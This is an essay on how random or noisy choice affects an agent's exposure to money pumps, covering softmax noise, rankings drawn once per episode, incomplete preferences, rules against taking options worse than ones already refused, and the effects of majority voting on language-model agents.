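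The agent's average loss per offer is highest at a moderate fee, because a tiny fee earns the trader little and the agent almost always refuses a huge one. If x is the fee d divided by the temperature T, the loss is highest where (x − 1)exp(x) = 1, which gives x ≈ 1.28. At a fee of 1.28T, the agent accepts 22% of offers and loses 0.28T per offer on average. Doubling the temperature doubles both this fee and the average loss, although the agent's ranking stays the same.

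This loss is never certain, because the agent might refuse every offer. After ten offers, the chance that it has lost nothing is 9%. After 100 offers, that chance is less than one in ten billion, so a loss is practically certain, and the agent has typically lost about 28T, give or take 5T. But every trade it accepted went against its own ranking, whereas the cyclic agent preferred to make each trade.

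This agent loses at most 0.28T on average in any one choice between two options, whether or not someone is trying to exploit it. It can lose more when there are more options. With one good option and nine equally bad ones, the expected loss can reach 1.10T. A trader could therefore gain by listing the same bad deal nine times, if the agent treats each copy as a separate option.

A constant tremble has no such limit. An agent that makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, whatever the stakes, loses a tenth of any fee on average, so the trader gains most by asking for everything the agent owns.

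Fees add up because the agent never gets the money back. It loses less from mistakes it can reverse. Suppose a softmax agent has utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C and a temperature of 1. The trader charges nothing and keeps offering to swap the agent's current option for one of the other two, picked at random. In the long run, the agent holds A 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%, which are also the softmax probabilities for a single choice among all three options. Its average utility is 0.42 below that of A, however many trades it makes.

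These free trades also distinguish the two kinds of agent. The softmax agent goes round the cycle equally often in both directions, while the cyclic agent that follows its preferences 70% of the time goes round about 13 times as often in one direction as in the other.

### Drawing a ranking for each trade or once per episode

The cost of randomness also depends on how often the agent makes a new random draw. Take the agent that draws one of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B with equal probability, and suppose that it holds A and faces the same three trades. If it draws a new ranking for every trade, it accepts each with probability 2/3, and all three with probability 8/27, or about 30%. If it draws one ranking at the start and keeps it, it never completes the cycle:

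| Ranking drawn | What the agent does | What it ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Refuses C | A |
| B, C, A | Accepts C, accepts B, refuses A | B |
| C, A, B | Accepts C, refuses B | C |

It always ends up with its current favourite. But an observer who asks only one question per episode would estimate the same choice probabilities for both versions of the agent.

The agent is protected only while it keeps the same ranking. If it draws a new ranking for a second episode and keeps what it holds, it can move from A to B or C in the first episode and then pay to return to A in the second. This happens 22% of the time.

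Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, imagines a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away. Suppose they lie in opposite directions. If the mule tosses a coin before every metre to choose its direction, it walks 25 metres on average to reach one of them. If it tosses only once, it walks five. In tasks with many steps, a Thompson sampling agent that redraws its beliefs at every step can similarly keep switching plans and fail to find anything that takes a long run of consistent actions to reach. Versions of Thompson sampling for such tasks therefore often draw one set of beliefs per episode and follow the best plan for it until the episode ends.

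Keeping one ranking resembles *resolute choice*, which the philosopher Edward McClennen proposed in 1990. As *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) explains, a resolute agent sticks to the strategy it judged best at the start. This may mean acting against its later preferences. An agent that keeps the ranking it drew has no such conflict, because every choice follows that ranking.

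A language model that handles each trade in a separate run makes new random draws every time. A developer could instead ask it once for a ranking and include that ranking in the prompt for every later trade.

### Options the agent cannot compare

In the earlier example, an agent has a flat (A) and prefers it to the same flat at a slightly higher rent (A-minus), but it cannot compare a houseboat (B) with either. A landlord offers it the houseboat in exchange for the flat, and if it accepts, he offers the flat back at the higher rent. If the agent tosses a coin each time, it keeps the flat half the time, ends up with the houseboat a quarter of the time, and with A-minus a quarter of the time. In the last case, it pays more for a flat it could have kept at the old rent.

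Gustafsson calls this a *non-forcing* money pump because the agent's preferences permit the losing choices without requiring them. He considers it a poor way to exploit anyone, since the landlord may just end up swapping a houseboat for a flat.

Random choice can still become expensive when it is repeated. If the landlord can raise only the flat's rent, the losses stop once the flat is so expensive that the agent clearly prefers the houseboat. If he can also raise the houseboat's mooring fee, he can alternate small increases between the two and make both options worse without limit.

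Thornley's proposed remedy in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) is never to choose an option worse than one already turned down. Once the agent has given up the flat at the old rent, it may not take the flat back at the higher rent (A-minus), so it keeps the houseboat. The agent now ends up with the flat at the old rent half the time and the houseboat the other half, and never with A-minus.

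The rule never makes the agent act against a strict preference, provided the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming, and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the rule excluded an option that the agent preferred to everything else still available. The excluded option must be worse than something the agent turned down earlier, so by transitivity everything else still available is worse than that earlier option too. The agent would have foreseen this and taken the earlier option.

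Petersen develops a similar rule and proves that it also works when outcomes depend on chance. He distinguishes agents that nobody can *force* into a sure loss from agents that also never accept one through an arbitrary choice. His rule meets both conditions.

A simpler policy is to trade only for something strictly better. This protects the agent from the landlord but can make it miss an improvement. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell consider an agent that has no preference between mushroom and anchovy pizza and refuses to trade either for the other. Suppose it has mushroom and prefers pepperoni to mushroom, but can get pepperoni only by first accepting anchovy. It refuses the anchovy and never gets the pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences lead agents to choose plans that are worse by their own standards. Petersen's rule avoids this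 result because the agent considers the whole series of trades. It accepts the anchovy and then either keeps it or trades it for pepperoni.

### Objections to the remedy

Gustafsson argues that an option should stop mattering once the agent has passed it up. When the landlord offers the flat at the higher rent, the old rent is no longer available, and the agent does not prefer the houseboat to the more expensive flat, so taking the flat does not seem irrational. If the agent made a mistake, it was giving up the flat earlier, so Gustafsson thinks a cautious agent would have kept it.

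But he shows that this caution exposes the agent to another pump. Suppose the landlord makes up to four offers in turn, stopping if the agent accepts one:

1. The same flat for £10 more a month.
2. The same flat for £20 more.
3. The houseboat.
4. The houseboat for £10 more.

An agent that refuses all four offers keeps its flat at the old rent. But at the fourth offer it might take the more expensive houseboat, since it can't compare that with the flat. To avoid this risk, it would take the cheaper houseboat at the third offer. At the second, it can't compare paying £20 more for the flat with getting the cheaper houseboat, so it might pay the £20. To avoid that risk, it agrees to pay £10 more at the first offer. It is certain to lose £10 a month, and this time its preferences and caution make the loss unavoidable.

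Under Thornley's rule, an agent that has refused to pay £10 more cannot later agree to pay £20 more, and one that has refused the cheaper houseboat cannot take the more expensive one, so it ends up with its original flat or the cheaper houseboat. Gustafsson objects that rationality does not require an agent to follow the rule. Thornley needs only the weaker claim that a capable agent might well follow it, since the rule prevents losses and never conflicts with the agent's preferences.

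Wentworth raises a different objection in his discussion with Petersen. Once the agent picks a plan at the start, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan, so the rule seems to fill the gaps in its preferences immediately. Petersen replies that an agent that picks the houseboat today might pick the flat if it faced the same decision again. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict that it will reach the hay, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay to water. Wentworth answers that, for making an agent accept shutdown, he cares about what it does after picking a plan. They agree about the behaviour within an episode, but not about whether it counts as completing the agent's preferences. Petersen also concedes that the gaps can partly close when unforeseen options appear, though he proves a limit on how far.

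To follow the rule, an agent also has to remember the options it has turned down. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a question on an online forum, argues that the standard pump works only on an agent that ignores the rest of the sequence. A language model that sees each offer in a fresh run is such an agent, unless the prompt lists the options it has already turned down. Even with memory, a noisy agent will sometimes break the rule. If it does so 10% of the time, it ends up with A-minus 5% of the time, compared with 25% without the rule.

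### Irrational preferences or imperfect execution

An agent that takes a loss over a series of trades may have irrational preferences, or it may have sensible preferences and act on them badly. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) notes that economists often treat vulnerability to money pumps as a sign of limited rationality, but that it is also a sign of cost-inefficiency. In its example, a consumer buys one basket of goods when a second basket costs 1 less, and later buys the second when the first costs 1 less. Buying the same baskets in the opposite order would have saved 2. That figure measures the waste but does not show whether the consumer has inconsistent tastes or made a mistake.

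Gustafsson's arguments concern irrational preferences, and they require the agent to know the whole series of offers in advance. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) point out in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that losing to someone who knows more is not a sign of irrationality. An agent that knows the offers can avoid the standard money pump by predicting its later choices and stopping early, so Gustafsson uses a version in which the agent pays first.

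His example is a professor choosing between three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). He prefers the higher rank when the salaries are close, but prefers C to A because it pays much more. Suppose he holds contract A, and the dean first offers to let him keep it, with no further offers, if he pays $20. If he refuses, the dean will offer B, and if he refuses that, C. He would take C over A at the last offer, so he would take B at the second, because he prefers it to C. His first choice is therefore between B and keeping A for $20, and he pays. He could have kept A for free by refusing every offer, but his preferences would lead him to take B when it was offered.

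A noisy professor with a coherent ranking can also be certain to lose $20. Suppose he values C at $500 less than A and knows that if the dean offers him C, he will accept it by mistake 10% of the time. Refusing to pay the $20 would cost him at least $50 on average, so he should pay, assuming he makes this first decision carefully. A certain loss therefore does not prove that an agent's preferences are irrational. Gustafsson's argument does not cover this case because it assumes that the agent will choose rationally later and trusts itself to do so.

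Even a successful money-pump argument does not show that violating an axiom is harmful in practice. Gustafsson says he does not aim to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects, or that anyone is likely to meet a trader who would exploit them. Avoiding exploitation also does not show that an agent is rational. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, discusses the long-standing objection that an agent may escape exploitation without resolving the underlying irrationality.

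Reducing the noise helps to distinguish random choice from incoherent preferences. The table shows the highest average amount per offer that a trader can take from each of two softmax agents. The first has a coherent ranking, and the trader asks it to pay a fee for nothing. The second has cyclic preferences and values each step round the cycle at 1, and the trader charges it a fee at every step.

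| Temperature | Coherent agent | Cyclic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Close to 0 | Close to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.81 |

At high temperatures, both agents lose a lot. As the temperature falls, the coherent agent's losses disappear, while the cyclic agent's eventually rise towards the full value of each step. Moderate noise protects the cyclic agent by making it refuse some trades that its preferences favour.

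### What averaging repairs

Asking the agent several times before each trade and following the majority answer reduces noise without changing the temperature. With nine samples, the coherent softmax agent accepts a fee of 1.28T about 3% of the time instead of 22%. A trader who knows this would lower the fee to about 0.5T, but the agent would then lose 0.11T per offer, down from 0.28T. The loss is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so reducing it to 0.03T takes about 100 samples. For one-token answers, choosing the answer with the higher logit removes the loss without sampling.

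Voting makes a cyclic agent worse. The agent that follows its cycle 70% of the time accepts all three trades 34% of the time without voting, and 73% of the time with nine votes per trade. Voting also makes the agent that draws a new ranking for every answer worse. On average, it votes for each trade in the cycle two thirds of the time, so nine votes per trade raise its chance of accepting all three from 30% to 63%. With enough votes, it would follow the cycle almost every time, although every ranking it draws is transitive.

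| Agent | Effect of many majority votes on each pair |
|---|---|
| One ranking with trembles or softmax noise | Repairs the choices |
| One ranking, with some pairs harder to compare | Repairs the choices, but hard pairs need more votes |
| Fixed cycle with noise | Makes the cycle more reliable |
| A new ranking drawn for each answer | Can turn a mixture of rankings into a fixed cycle |
| One ranking with limited attention | Can produce a fixed cycle, if the agent often overlooks its favourite |
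| Indifferent agent with position bias | Can produce a fixed cycle, unless the votes balance the order |
| Options it cannot compare, settled by coin toss | Leaves the choices random, so the agent can still end up with A-minus |
| Deliberate mixing, as in a penalty kick | Removes the randomness the agent needs |

Averaging scores can avoid the cycles that voting on pairs produces. Suppose the agent that redraws its ranking gives its first choice a score of 2, its second 1 and its third 0. Over many draws, A, B and C all average about 1, so the agent treats them as nearly tied. These averages can't form a cycle because each option has a single number, provided the agent scores each option separately or all of them together. If a language model's logits are averaged from separate pairwise questions, the resulting preferences can still form a cycle.
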